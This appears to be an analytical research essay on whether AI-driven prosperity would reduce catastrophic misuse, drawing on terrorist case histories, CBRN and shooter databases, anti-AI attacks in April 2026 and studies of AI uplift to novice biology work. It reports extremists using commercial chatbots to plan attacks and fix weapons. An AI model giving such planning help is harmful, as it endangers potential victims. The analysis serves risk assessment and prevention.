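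The Rajneeshees wanted to keep voters at home on election day, not to kill large numbers of people, though they are often listed with Aum. When they realised they could not win, they withdrew their candidates and dropped the larger poisoning. Aum, by contrast, became more dangerous after losing its election. The Rajneeshees were a threat because of what they hoped to gain, so permission to build their city might have prevented the attack. It is hard to name any concession that would have satisfied Asahara after 1990.

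### Theodore Kaczynski

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, gave up the kind of comfortable life that, according to opportunity-cost theory, people try to protect. He entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate in mathematics and taught at the University of California, Berkeley, before resigning in 1969. He later moved to a cabin in Montana without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23, and one bomb could have destroyed an airliner.

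Ted Kaczynski's manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which The Washington Post printed in 1995, argues that people need goals that take serious effort to reach. He wrote that modern society meets their physical needs in return for little more than obedience, so they fill their lives with substitutes that never satisfy them. He wanted the industrial system to collapse, and accepted that this would cause chaos and great suffering.

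Kaczynski's complaint was therefore partly about abundance. He would have seen a society in which machines did nearly everything as the final stage of the problem. His stated philosophy may not have been his only motive. He also wrote in his private journals of wanting personal revenge, and a court-appointed psychiatrist provisionally diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia, a diagnosis he rejected. Better psychiatric care might conceivably have helped, if he had accepted it.

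Kaczynski's case also shows how little money a determined person may need. He lived on a few hundred dollars a year with help from his family, and his brother David later feared that money he had lent Kaczynski had helped pay for the last two killings. Poverty limited what Kaczynski could do but did not weaken his motive, and a guaranteed income would have given him more to spend.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

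Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001 and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

Prosecutors argued that Bruce Ivins feared for the anthrax vaccine programme on which he had worked for two decades. Critics were blaming the vaccine for soldiers' illnesses, and prosecutors believed he wanted an attack to show that the country still needed it. Investigators also pointed to his long history of mental illness. He had a secure government job and a family. If prosecutors were right about his motive, a larger income would not have removed it, because money would not have rescued the programme or his standing as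 an expert.

The case against Bruce Ivins for the 2001 anthrax letters was circumstantial. No direct evidence placed him at the mailbox where the letters were posted, and several colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the anthrax unnoticed. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The motive is even less certain than his guilt, because investigators inferred it after settling on him as a suspect.

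The sender also told recipients to take an antibiotic, so the aim may have been to frighten the country more than to kill as many people as possible. The case is therefore better evidence about who is able to carry out a technically demanding attack than about who wants mass death. If Ivins was the sender, he gained that ability through decades of secure, well-funded employment.

### Objections to human life

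On 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old man died when he set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. His recordings and writings expressed an extreme form of anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. He objected that nobody had asked whether he wanted to be born. Federal prosecutors charged a second man, who shared these views, with supplying materials, but he died in custody in June 2025, before trial.

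Most anti-natalists, including the philosophers who developed the idea, reject violence. The bomber had also written about the recent death of a close friend, so grief may have mattered as much as philosophy. Little is publicly known about his finances, but his stated complaint was that people cannot consent to being born, which higher living standards cannot change.

*Who Would Destroy the World?*, a 2018 article by the philosopher Émile Torres, identifies several types of people who might want humanity to end: believers in a cleansing apocalypse, people who think extinction is the only way to end suffering, radical environmentalists who regard humans as a blight, and people with private reasons such as rage. Abundance might weaken the case for extinction for someone moved by human suffering, though not if they also count the suffering of wild animals. Its effect on the environmentalists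 would depend on whether growth came with more or less damage to nature.

People who want to kill most of humanity are rare, but they exist. In 1972 two college students in Chicago founded a group called R.I.S.E. and planned to kill most of humanity so that a chosen few could start again in harmony with nature. Some of their recruits went to the authorities. The students' goal closely resembles the most extreme statement on the need-for-chaos scale, but they began preparing to carry it out rather than only agreeing with it on a questionnaire.

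Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman reviewed such cases in *Existential Terrorism* (2023) and concluded that these groups' ambitions have always far exceeded their abilities. An attack that directly ended humanity would take extraordinary capability. Terrorists with modest means could still contribute to extinction by sabotaging defences against another catastrophe or setting off a wider conflict, but only in very unusual circumstances. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged the overall risk extremely low in the near to medium term. Their judgement depends on what terrorists are able to do, so it offers little reassurance about how many people would attempt such an attack if it became easy.

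### Doctors accused in India

Two investigations in India in November 2025 concerned people with a great deal to lose. Police in Gujarat arrested three men, including a doctor from Hyderabad who had trained in China. The police alleged that the doctor was preparing the poison ricin for an attack and was in contact with a handler linked to the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan.

Days later, on 10 November, a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi, killing more than a dozen people. Investigators identified the driver as a doctor who taught at a medical college outside the city and who died in the explosion. Police had just arrested other doctors connected to the college and seized a very large quantity of explosive material. They linked the group to Jaish-e-Mohammed, a jihadist organisation based in Pakistan that fights Indian rule in Kashmir.

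India's federal counter-terrorism force, the National Investigation Agency, took over the Delhi investigation. The accounts of both plots come from police and investigators, not from a trial, and the accused may dispute them. The driver can no longer explain whether he meant to attack that place or was moving explosives in a panic after the arrests.

If the allegations are true, the suspects already had a professional education and an income far above the Indian average, which are things development programmes try to provide. Their motives appear to have been religious and political. Doctors are also closer than most people to having the skills needed for a poison plot. Gambetta and Hertog found that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamists, but two cases can't show that doctors are too.

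### Teenagers seeking status through cruelty

Since 2025, US authorities have used the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who commit crimes out of hatred for society as a whole and want it to collapse. Many belong to loose online networks such as 764, which a teenager in Texas founded in 2021. Members are often adolescents. They coerce other children into harming themselves and other people, and gain status by showing the group what they have made someone do.

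An adolescent's wealth is mostly his parents', and his rank in a chat group depends on cruelty rather than money. A richer family could give him a better computer and more privacy. It could also give him better schools, more supervised activities and access to a psychologist, any of which might offer him another way to be admired. The schools, activities and psychologist require adults' time and attention, and families who can pay for these often don't.

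Killing can become a competition for rank in other online communities too. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) describes AI-made images on the extreme right that show past mass murderers dancing or working as DJs, usually with the number of people they killed printed over the image. Notoriety is already a positional good, and these numbers let viewers rank the killers by how many people they killed.

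Most offences connected to these networks are exploitation and assault, and most members will never attempt a mass killing. It's unclear how many members believe in the collapse they talk about. A 15-year-old may repeat the slogans for the same reason he commits the abuse, to impress other members.

### Who has used AI to plan violence

The people known to have used AI to plan violence are varied, and few of them were trying to kill thousands. VOX-Pol lists documented AI use in attacks in Las Vegas, Palm Springs, and Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and at Florida State University. In Las Vegas, a decorated, serving US special forces soldier with a steady military salary blew up a rented vehicle outside a hotel in January 2025, killing only himself. He had little in common economically with the Palm Springs attacker, an anti-natalist in his twenties.

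The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 (*“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, 2026). The paper mentions the recent arrest of a Montreal teenager whom police suspect of planning a school attack. The count includes only cases in which someone noticed the use of AI, usually because police had searched a suspect's devices after an arrest or an attack, so it would miss a careful user who was never caught.

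The most detailed evidence comes from 57 interviews that Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria, a much poorer place. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both main factions had used commercial chatbots to plan operations, troubleshoot their weapons and review attacks afterwards. Juelich writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that the group began using AI years ago.

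Boko Haram recruits in one of Nigeria's poorest regions, and material need seems to bring in some members. The aid organisation Mercy Corps interviewed 47 former members for a 2016 report and found that some had accepted a loan for a small business or joined hoping to get one. But the report found no typical recruit. Some had jobs and others did not, friends and relatives drew many in, and the group forced others to join.

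Former members told Juelich that the factions had set up specialist units to handle AI accounts and paid subscriptions, and that ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. Operatives linked to the Islamic State visited between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders and bring laptops. The people who used AI were not the poorest recruits. AI might in principle help volunteers whom an organisation rejects, but these factions controlled access even among their own members.

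A former fighter said that the group had once sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and that after consulting AI it learned that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. If a group can carry out the same attack with a tenth of the people, prosperity would have to dissuade a much larger share of potential recruits before attacks became difficult.

The advice was not always good. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and all her evidence comes from former members' recollections.

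Boko Haram's known use of AI is conventional, but some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, and some expressed openness to them. A movement can therefore recruit partly through poverty while its commanders have ambitions that have little to do with poverty. Business loans from another source might leave the group with fewer fighters but would not necessarily change its commanders' aims.

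### How many look materially driven?

Sorted by motive, the cases look like this.

| Motive | Case | Money and skills | Would more wealth have changed the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing on an apocalypse | Aum Shinrikyo | About $1 billion; trained scientists | No sign of it |
| Religious and political cause | Ricin plot alleged in Gujarat | A doctor and two others | Probably not |
| Religious and political cause | Delhi car bombing | Doctors | Probably not |
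| Religious and political cause | Boko Haram | Poor region; AI specialists among the commanders | For some recruits, but not clearly for leaders |
| Ending or remaking human life | R.I.S.E. | College students | No sign of it |
| Ending or remaking human life | Palm Springs bombing | Finances largely unknown | Probably not |
| Destroying industrial society | Kaczynski | Poor by choice; doctorate in mathematics | No; he objected to easy living |
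| Local power | Rajneeshee leaders | Rich commune; educated members | No |
| Professional standing | Anthrax letters, if Ivins sent them | Secure job; expert knowledge | Probably not |
| Rank within a group | Nihilistic networks | Mostly adolescents | Only indirectly |

Material need looks like an important part of the explanation in only one of the ten cases, Boko Haram, where it explains why some recruits joined. Money was not the main motive in any of them.

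These cases became famous because they were strange or alarming, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, one case in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. The entries also mix individuals with whole movements, and a movement of thousands will include people with many different motives.

Poverty could make people more likely to attempt mass killing even if most attackers were comfortable, because most people in rich countries are comfortable. Suppose that 5% of a population is poor, the rest live comfortably, and a poor person is ten times as likely to attempt a mass killing. About two thirds of the attackers would still be comfortable, but ending poverty would cut the number of attackers by nearly a third if the formerly poor then behaved like everyone else. The cases are therefore strong evidence against the idea that prosperity would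 leave almost nobody willing to attempt mass killing, but much weaker evidence against a moderate reduction.

### Less famous poisonings

Money plays a larger role in databases of obscure and failed plots. *Toxic Terror*, a collection of case studies edited by Jonathan Tucker in 2000, describes a 1994 survey that found more than 244 chemical and biological incidents in 26 countries since the First World War. Only 25% were linked to political motives. Criminals, people with psychosis, disgruntled employees and others were responsible for the rest.

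That survey used a broad definition that included deliberate contamination of food, water and drugs. About 60% of the incidents involved actual use, 30% were threats, and 10% involved only acquiring a substance. A blackmailer who threatens to poison a company's products wants money, so a good income might well stop him. But killing thousands of customers would defeat his purpose. The incidents that prosperity seems most likely to prevent are therefore mostly not attempts at mass killing.

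Researchers at START built the POICN database (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors) to record CBRN plots, attempts to obtain materials, and attacks since 1990, including many that failed or attracted little attention. It covers people and groups with ideological motives and leaves out ordinary criminals. This selection will make money look less important than it does in the 1994 survey.

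POICN's rule also excludes some people who matter for catastrophic misuse. A scientist who attacked to protect his career, as prosecutors said Ivins did, doesn't fit easily into a database of ideological violence, nor does a teenager who wants to impress an online group. POICN covers organised movements such as Aum better than it covers people with private motives.

The number of serious attempts is very small under any definition. In the researcher Seth Carus's database for 1900 to 1998, as summarised by A.T. Still University, 25 non-state actors showed significant interest in biological agents. Eight acquired or developed them, five are commonly believed to have used them since 1960, and two caused significant harm, which rose to three with the later anthrax letters.

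With so few successes, one more rich cult or poor extortionist would change the apparent profile of a biological attacker. The 17 who were interested but acquired nothing may be more useful for thinking about the future, since they show that more people have been willing than the record of attacks suggests. If AI had helped three of them acquire biological agents, the number who did so would have risen from eight to eleven, with no change in how many people wanted them.

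### Mass shooters' money and crises

Mass shooters are easier to study because there are more of them. The FBI report *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States* (2018) examined 63 people who opened fire in public places between 2000 and 2013. In the year before the attack, 62% had struggled with their mental health, such as with depression or anxiety, 49% had been under financial strain, and 35% had had problems connected with work. The shooters had experienced an average of 3.6 separate sources of stress.

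Half is a much larger share than in the ten cases above, but the study had no comparison group. Many Americans are short of money in any given year, and nearly all of them harm nobody. As with job loss among extremists, a shooter's other troubles may also have caused the financial strain, rather than the reverse.

The criminologists Jillian Peterson and James Densley built a database of American mass shooters going back to 1966. They found that more than 80% had been in a noticeable crisis beforehand, and that most had been suicidal before the attack or meant to die in it. Having more to lose can hardly deter someone who already wants to die, but more money could help earlier, if it prevented an eviction or divorce that would have set off the crisis.

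Wealth did not stop the deadliest of these attackers. The man who killed 58 people at a Las Vegas music festival in 2017 (two more victims died later) was a property investor and heavy gambler who had been a millionaire. Police found that his fortune had fallen sharply in the two years before the attack. That fits Gurr's theory of loss better than absolute poverty does, but FBI analysts found no single clear motive.

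Most shootings also require less skill and preparation than an attack with weapons of mass destruction. In the United States, a person in crisis can obtain a gun and act within days. Aum spent years on its weapons and Kaczynski carried on for 17, and a passing financial emergency did not sustain either project. Income support and crisis care might therefore prevent a fair number of shootings but reach few of the people patient enough to attempt something far larger.

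## Violence linked to AI's economic disruption

Hassabis expects a turbulent transition before abundance, in which some people may lose their jobs and status before cheap goods or a universal income make up for any of the loss. AI could therefore increase the number of people willing to cause a catastrophe for some years before reducing it. During those same years, AI systems may also be getting better at helping attackers.

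Most research on AI and terrorism is about how terrorists use the technology. In April 2026 the terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argued that AI also changes the conditions that lead people to violence, whether or not those people use it.

### How AI could create grievances

Veilleux-Lepage sorts the likely complaints into three domains.

| Domain | What people may resent | Example |
|---|---|---|
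| Economic order | Losing work or bearing local costs while a few companies collect the gains | A town near a data centre faces higher electricity prices and a strained water supply |
| State and institutional power | Governments that fail to regulate AI, or that use it for surveillance, policing and war | Residents vote for rules on AI, and industry lobbying overrides them |
| Social and personal life | Isolation, loss of identity and direct injury | A parent blames a chatbot for a child's suicide |

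Fear that AI will wipe out humanity belongs to the second domain, because people who have this fear often think governments are failing to prevent a disaster. Unlike the other grievances, it concerns a harm that has not happened yet.

In all three domains, people may find nobody to blame. When an algorithm rejects a benefits claim, its designers may have finished their work months earlier and known nothing about the claimant. Veilleux-Lepage calls this the accountability gap. He argues that anger then shifts to whoever or whatever visibly represents the system, such as a chief executive, a local councillor or a data centre. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes his conclusion that the gap is "a counterterrorism variable", meaning that rules that make someone answerable for AI's decisions might also prevent violence.

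The shift to a substitute target is the weakest step in the argument. Veilleux-Lepage notes that people mobilise more readily when they can name who harmed them, so they might become resigned instead of violent when nobody is obviously responsible. His evidence that they find substitutes is a selection of historical cases, including the killing of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. In an Emerson College poll a week later, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing completely or somewhat acceptable. The case shows how much anger a named executive can attract, but it is weak evidence about harm that nobody seems to have caused, because people knew whom they blamed.

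Veilleux-Lepage argues that the speed of AI's spread makes all of this worse. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, whereas electricity took decades to reach nearly all American homes. Courts, benefit systems and labour laws take years to adapt. If people lose their livelihoods before then, they may decide that they have no lawful way to get help. He considers that belief the most consistent precondition for turning a grievance into violence.

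His main precedent is the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their 1811 campaign. Violence against machines seems to have receded as regulation and welfare improved over the following decades, though historians disagree. The government also sent troops and hanged machine-breakers, which may also have reduced the violence.

Veilleux-Lepage builds on Mauro Lubrano's *Stop the Machines*, the first academic book on anti-technology extremism. Lubrano distinguishes three kinds of complaint: that technology takes people's work and widens inequality, that it robs life of meaning, and that it threatens humanity or nature. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) names the three movements in which Lubrano found such ideas: insurrectionary anarchism, eco-extremism and eco-fascism. Their followers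 see technology as a single machine of interdependent parts and conclude that they must dismantle all of it.

Sharing AI's profits would address only the first of the complaints Lubrano identifies. The other two could grow as AI took over more work, even if everyone lived comfortably. Veilleux-Lepage also expects anger at AI to spread well beyond Lubrano's three movements, to people who belong to no movement.

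### Many grievances and few attackers

Hundreds of millions of people already have complaints of this kind, and almost none of them attack anyone. Veilleux-Lepage raises this objection himself and counts fewer than a handful of alleged attackers so far. He replies that grievance is necessary for this violence but not sufficient. The usual processes of radicalisation act on people who already have a grievance, and lead very few of them to violence.

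The reply is reasonable, but it limits what the theory can predict. Suppose 300 million people resent AI and four of them, or one in 75 million, attack someone. If job losses doubled the number of resentful people and the rate stayed the same, there would be eight attackers. A large increase would require a higher rate, which the number of aggrieved people does not determine. A movement that recruits people or a widely admired first attack, for instance, could raise it.

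It is also uncertain that removing the grievance would remove the attacker. Someone drawn to violence for other reasons might simply find another cause.

Veilleux-Lepage offers his three domains as categories for others to study. He does not test a hypothesis or forecast how much violence there will be or when. Nearly all his examples come from North America and Western Europe, and he expects grievances about AI to look different in China, India and the Gulf.

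GNET cites one statistical study, which found "a robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. Like the other surveys of support for violence, it doesn't show that the fear came first or that people who approve of violence would take part in it.

### The attacks of April 2026

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set an outside gate on fire and injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The authorities say he had travelled to California to kill Altman, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026).

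Prosecutors allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. They say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

Moreno-Gama faces federal and state charges. The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), dated 13 April, accuses him of attempting to destroy property and of possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under federal law. California prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker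 Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

On 8 July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August. At that hearing, prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. The public defender said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage.

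He may not have acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the attacker's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, though the call is only slight evidence of a conspiracy.

Four days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he slept. A note under his doormat read "No Data Centers". Less than a week earlier, Gibson had supported a data centre project in his district despite residents' protests about its effects on the environment and the neighbourhood. The note suggests a motive but doesn't identify the gunman.

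On 12 April, after a shot was allegedly fired towards Altman's property, San Francisco police arrested two more people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a gun, an offence that does not imply any political purpose.

### Lost income and fear of extinction

Neither of the two main attacks looks like revenge for a lost job. Moreno-Gama had a part-time job at a pizzeria and attended a community college, according to AP. He wrote about humanity's "impending extinction" and posted about 34 messages on the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. In the Indianapolis attack, the apparent grievance was a building project.

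Prosperity would affect these motives differently. A displaced worker angry about lost wages might accept compensation, but a person who thinks advanced AI will kill everyone would not. The cheap goods would come from the systems they fear, and they would see rapid progress towards abundance as the disaster getting closer. If the defence is right about Moreno-Gama's psychosis, earlier treatment might have done more to prevent the attack than any amount of money.

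*US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* also connects fear of AI with killings linked to the Zizians, a small group that emerged from California's rationalist community, where many people worry about AI. But the dead included a landlord and a US Border Patrol agent, neither of whom was involved in building AI. The article draws on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from federal and local agencies, which now treat anti-technology extremists as a domestic threat.

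The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation in New York, found that calls to destroy data centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in the online discussions it monitored. In 2025, protesters in Nepal set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country, but it was not an AI facility, and the protesters were angry about corruption, inequality and unemployment in general.

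By the following spring, according to The Soufan Center (2026), most violent rhetoric about AI still threatened data centres, while local officials had become frequent targets of abuse. Hostile comments are a poor guide to whether an attack will follow. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* advises analysts to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, the means to attack and steps towards an attack.

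### Whether anger at AI could become a lasting cause

In *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (September 2025), the risk consultancy RANE found only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure, but judged AI very likely to inflame existing extremist ideologies and create new ones. McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), published by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how and why other terrorist causes emerged.

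Veilleux-Lepage finds the same three conditions behind earlier campaigns against technology: people believe that a technology is doing concentrated harm, they see no lawful way to stop it, and they can identify someone responsible. The Earth Liberation Front, a loose network of radical environmentalists, first targeted logging and later destroyed genetically modified crops at university farms. It carried out 239 significant arsons and bombings between 1995 and 2010. Data centres could attract a similar campaign, because people who dislike AI for different reasons can all object to the same building.

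False claims about a technology can also lead people to attack it. In the spring of 2020, people attacked mobile phone masts because they believed that 5G signals were connected with COVID-19. Fixing the real harms of AI would therefore not necessarily prevent a similar wave of sabotage.

Two politically motivated attacks within five days is a small number, but not a trivial one by American standards. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) covers about 73 incidents, of which ISD could link only 35 to an extremist ideology or a subculture of nihilistic violence. Nihilistic subcultures accounted for 16, supporters of the Islamic State for six, and anti-government beliefs and white supremacy for three each. Two or three attacks a year by people who hate AI would be close to the totals for some long-established movements, though numbers this small can double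 or fall to zero by chance.

### Lost standing and displaced graduates

People who lose work to a machine may lose respect as well as pay. Veilleux-Lepage relies on the political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, who found that a perceived decline in social standing predicts support for the radical right better than material position does. They used surveys from 20 developed democracies that asked people where they stood in society. Among people with the same income, those who feel lower in standing are more likely to support these parties. Gidron and Hall argued that economic and cultural changes had together reduced the standing of men without a university education.

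If status works this way for violence too, a universal income could restore a displaced worker's living standard but leave most of the resentment in place. Automation may even make it seem that the worker's skill was never worth as much as they had thought. But Gidron and Hall studied voting. Tens of millions of people vote for radical-right parties without hurting anyone, and for some of them, supporting a party that takes up their complaint may be an alternative to violence. Surveys of this kind also do not establish whether low standing draws people to a party or the party's message persuades them that they have been pushed down.

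Earlier machines mostly replaced manual and mid-skilled workers, whereas AI threatens the jobs and status of people starting careers in software, finance, law and consulting. These people have studied for years expecting good positions, so they could experience relative deprivation even if they never become poor. If AI left them without the jobs they had trained for, Azam's model would predict more terrorism.

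For catastrophic misuse, the skill of displaced people may matter more than their number. Benmelech and colleagues' estimate for Palestinian districts implies that a rise in unemployment of five percentage points would raise the share of suicide attackers with some higher education from a fifth to just over a quarter. Nobody has shown that the estimate applies outside that conflict or to people working alone. It also reflects how organisations with more volunteers than they needed chose among them, and no such organisation is now recruiting unemployed lawyers and programmers to fight AI.

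Some aggrieved graduates would already work at the institutions they resented. Veilleux-Lepage describes two kinds of insider whom counter-terrorism agencies mostly overlook: an employee whom automation has displaced or devalued, and an AI researcher who comes to believe that the work is morally wrong. Severance pay and a respected new role might appease the employee, but money is less likely to sway the researcher, who has usually had a high salary all along. Either would know a laboratory's weaknesses, but Veilleux-Lepage presents both only as possibilities.

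### Whether AI has displaced many workers yet

Forecasts of job losses are dramatic, and some come from the heads of AI companies. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate about half of junior office jobs in fields such as finance, law and technology within five years, and perhaps much sooner. Altman told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that some kinds of job could be "totally, totally gone". Veilleux-Lepage also cites a World Economic Forum projection that 92 million jobs will disappear worldwide by 2030. The projection covers all the large trends affecting work, not only AI, and includes 170 million new jobs.

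The labour-market evidence of 2026 is mixed and does not show displacement on the scale of those forecasts, so the economic part of the argument is still mostly about the future. For the same reason, the small number of attacks so far is weak reassurance. If few people have lost their careers to AI, nobody has yet observed how a large number of such people would behave.

Violence could begin before the job losses, though. The Soufan Center suggested in 2025 that people's beliefs about AI's effect on employment may matter more than its actual effect. In a March 2026 NBC poll, unfavourable views of AI led favourable ones by 44 points among Americans aged 18 to 34, while favourable views led by two points among men over 50. Veilleux-Lepage reads the gap as a sign that opinion follows exposure to job loss. But young people differ from older men in many other ways, and they have also heard AI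 executives predict that the jobs they are training for will disappear.

If actual job losses drive the anger, retraining and income support could reduce it. If the anger comes from a belief that AI is taking jobs, even a generous policy may have little effect when people distrust it or haven't heard of it, and a confident forecast of mass unemployment could do harm even if it turned out to be wrong.

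### Whether any of the attackers wanted mass deaths

Violence against technology has mostly targeted machines, buildings and specific people. The Luddites broke textile machines, and the Earth Liberation Front burned property. In 2024 a German group sabotaged the power supply of Tesla's factory near Berlin, which stopped production and forced 12,000 workers to leave the site. Kaczynski, whom GNET calls the ideological forefather of modern anti-technology extremism, chose most of his victims for their part in the industrial system, though one of his bombs endangered everyone aboard an airliner.

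Of the April 2026 cases, only the alleged threat at OpenAI's headquarters was a threat to kill many people. If prosecutors are right, Moreno-Gama wanted everyone in an office building to die, which would still be far below the scale of catastrophic misuse. The shots in Indianapolis could have killed Gibson or anyone else at home, and the note concerned one local decision. Veilleux-Lepage warns that a large AI conference would gather many potential victims in a lightly guarded place, but he describes no attack on one.

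People who attack AI companies for taking jobs have little reason to seek mass deaths, because they want their livelihoods back, along with the society that supplied them. The behavior of people who fear human extinction from AI is harder to predict. Most of them want to save lives, which gives them a strong reason to reject mass killing. But someone certain that AI will kill eight billion people could persuade themselves that almost any number of deaths would be justified to prevent it. None of the people accused in April 2026 is known to have reasoned this way about killing thousands.

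## What the evidence means for estimates of AI misuse

The earlier formula for successful attacks, *W × p*, combined trying and succeeding in a single chance. Separating them shows more clearly where AI and abundance would act:

*expected successful attacks per year = W × a × s*

*W* is the size of the willing pool, *a* is the chance that one of its members attempts an attack in a given year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

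In an invented example, 1,000 people are willing to carry out an attack, 1% of them make an attempt each year, and 0.1% of attempts succeed. That gives 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. If AI makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed and abundance halves the pool of willing people, the rate rises to 0.05 a year, five times the starting figure. The chance of at least one success within 20 years rises from 18% to 63%. Abundance would have to dissuade 90% of the pool to cancel out a tenfold rise in the success rate, *s*.

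Abundance may not affect that many people. If only 30% of the pool has a material motive, removing all of them from it cuts the risk by 30%, and further growth doesn't reduce the risk any more. This assumes they are as dangerous as the rest. If their attempts were only a third as likely to succeed as other people's, removing them would cut the risk by an eighth.

### Motive without ability

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague is probably a disciplined molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such a person would kill huge numbers of people only out of malice, intense grievance or instability. A disturbed loner may want to do it but lacks the skill. Amodei worries that AI will break the correlation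 by guiding the loner through a long technical process and helping to correct mistakes.

The part about the biologist repeats the opportunity-cost argument, which seems to conflict with the evidence that many terrorists are well educated. Amodei answers in a footnote that if a successful attack requires great ability, the people who succeed must be highly able, even if able people are less willing than others to attack. He predicts that if attacks no longer required such ability, a substantial number of less able people with the motive to kill would start to do so, as already happens with school shootings.

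Suppose that 1% of a population of 100 million have the ability to carry out a catastrophic attack, and that one in 100,000 of them is willing to do so. Among the other 99 million, one in 10,000 is willing. The population then contains 10 willing people who could carry out an attack and 9,900 who could not. A researcher who studied only successful attackers would find that all of them were highly skilled, even though skilled people were a tenth as likely to be willing. Recruiters' screening similarly distorts the record of organised groups, but the ability threshold also distorts the record of people who act alone.

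If AI gave the necessary ability to just 1% of the 9,900, the number of people both willing and able would rise from 10 to 109.

### How far AI has lowered the threshold

The evidence on ability differs between computer-based and laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to large language models greatly improved novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks, often to expert level or beyond.

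The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from the summer of 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reported that 5.2% of those with language models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant.

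Amodei gives a higher estimate for the same period, writing that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The Active Site trial is good evidence that those models did not greatly improve novices' laboratory work, but it had too few successes to rule out a moderate effect. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the trial offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026.

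### The best case for abundance

People who are willing to carry out a catastrophic attack but lack the skill may be poorer than the attackers on record and more responsive to material conditions. If so, abundance would prevent more attacks as AI spread the ability to carry them out. In the example, halving willingness among the less skilled would prevent no catastrophic attacks today, because none of them can carry one out. Once AI had enabled 1% of them, the same change would cut the number of people both willing and able from 109 to about 60.

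Biographies of successful high-skill attackers can't refute this argument, because it concerns less skilled people. Attacks that need little skill are better evidence, and about half of the active shooters in the FBI's study had been under financial strain. But income had almost no connection with radical attitudes in the surveys of support for violence, which cover people of all abilities.

Amodei's description of the people held back also gives the argument too little support. He describes them as disturbed and undisciplined, but doesn't say they are poor. Someone who never finished a degree because of severe mental illness may have both a low income and a wish to kill, without the income having caused the wish.

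### Whether experts are likelier to try

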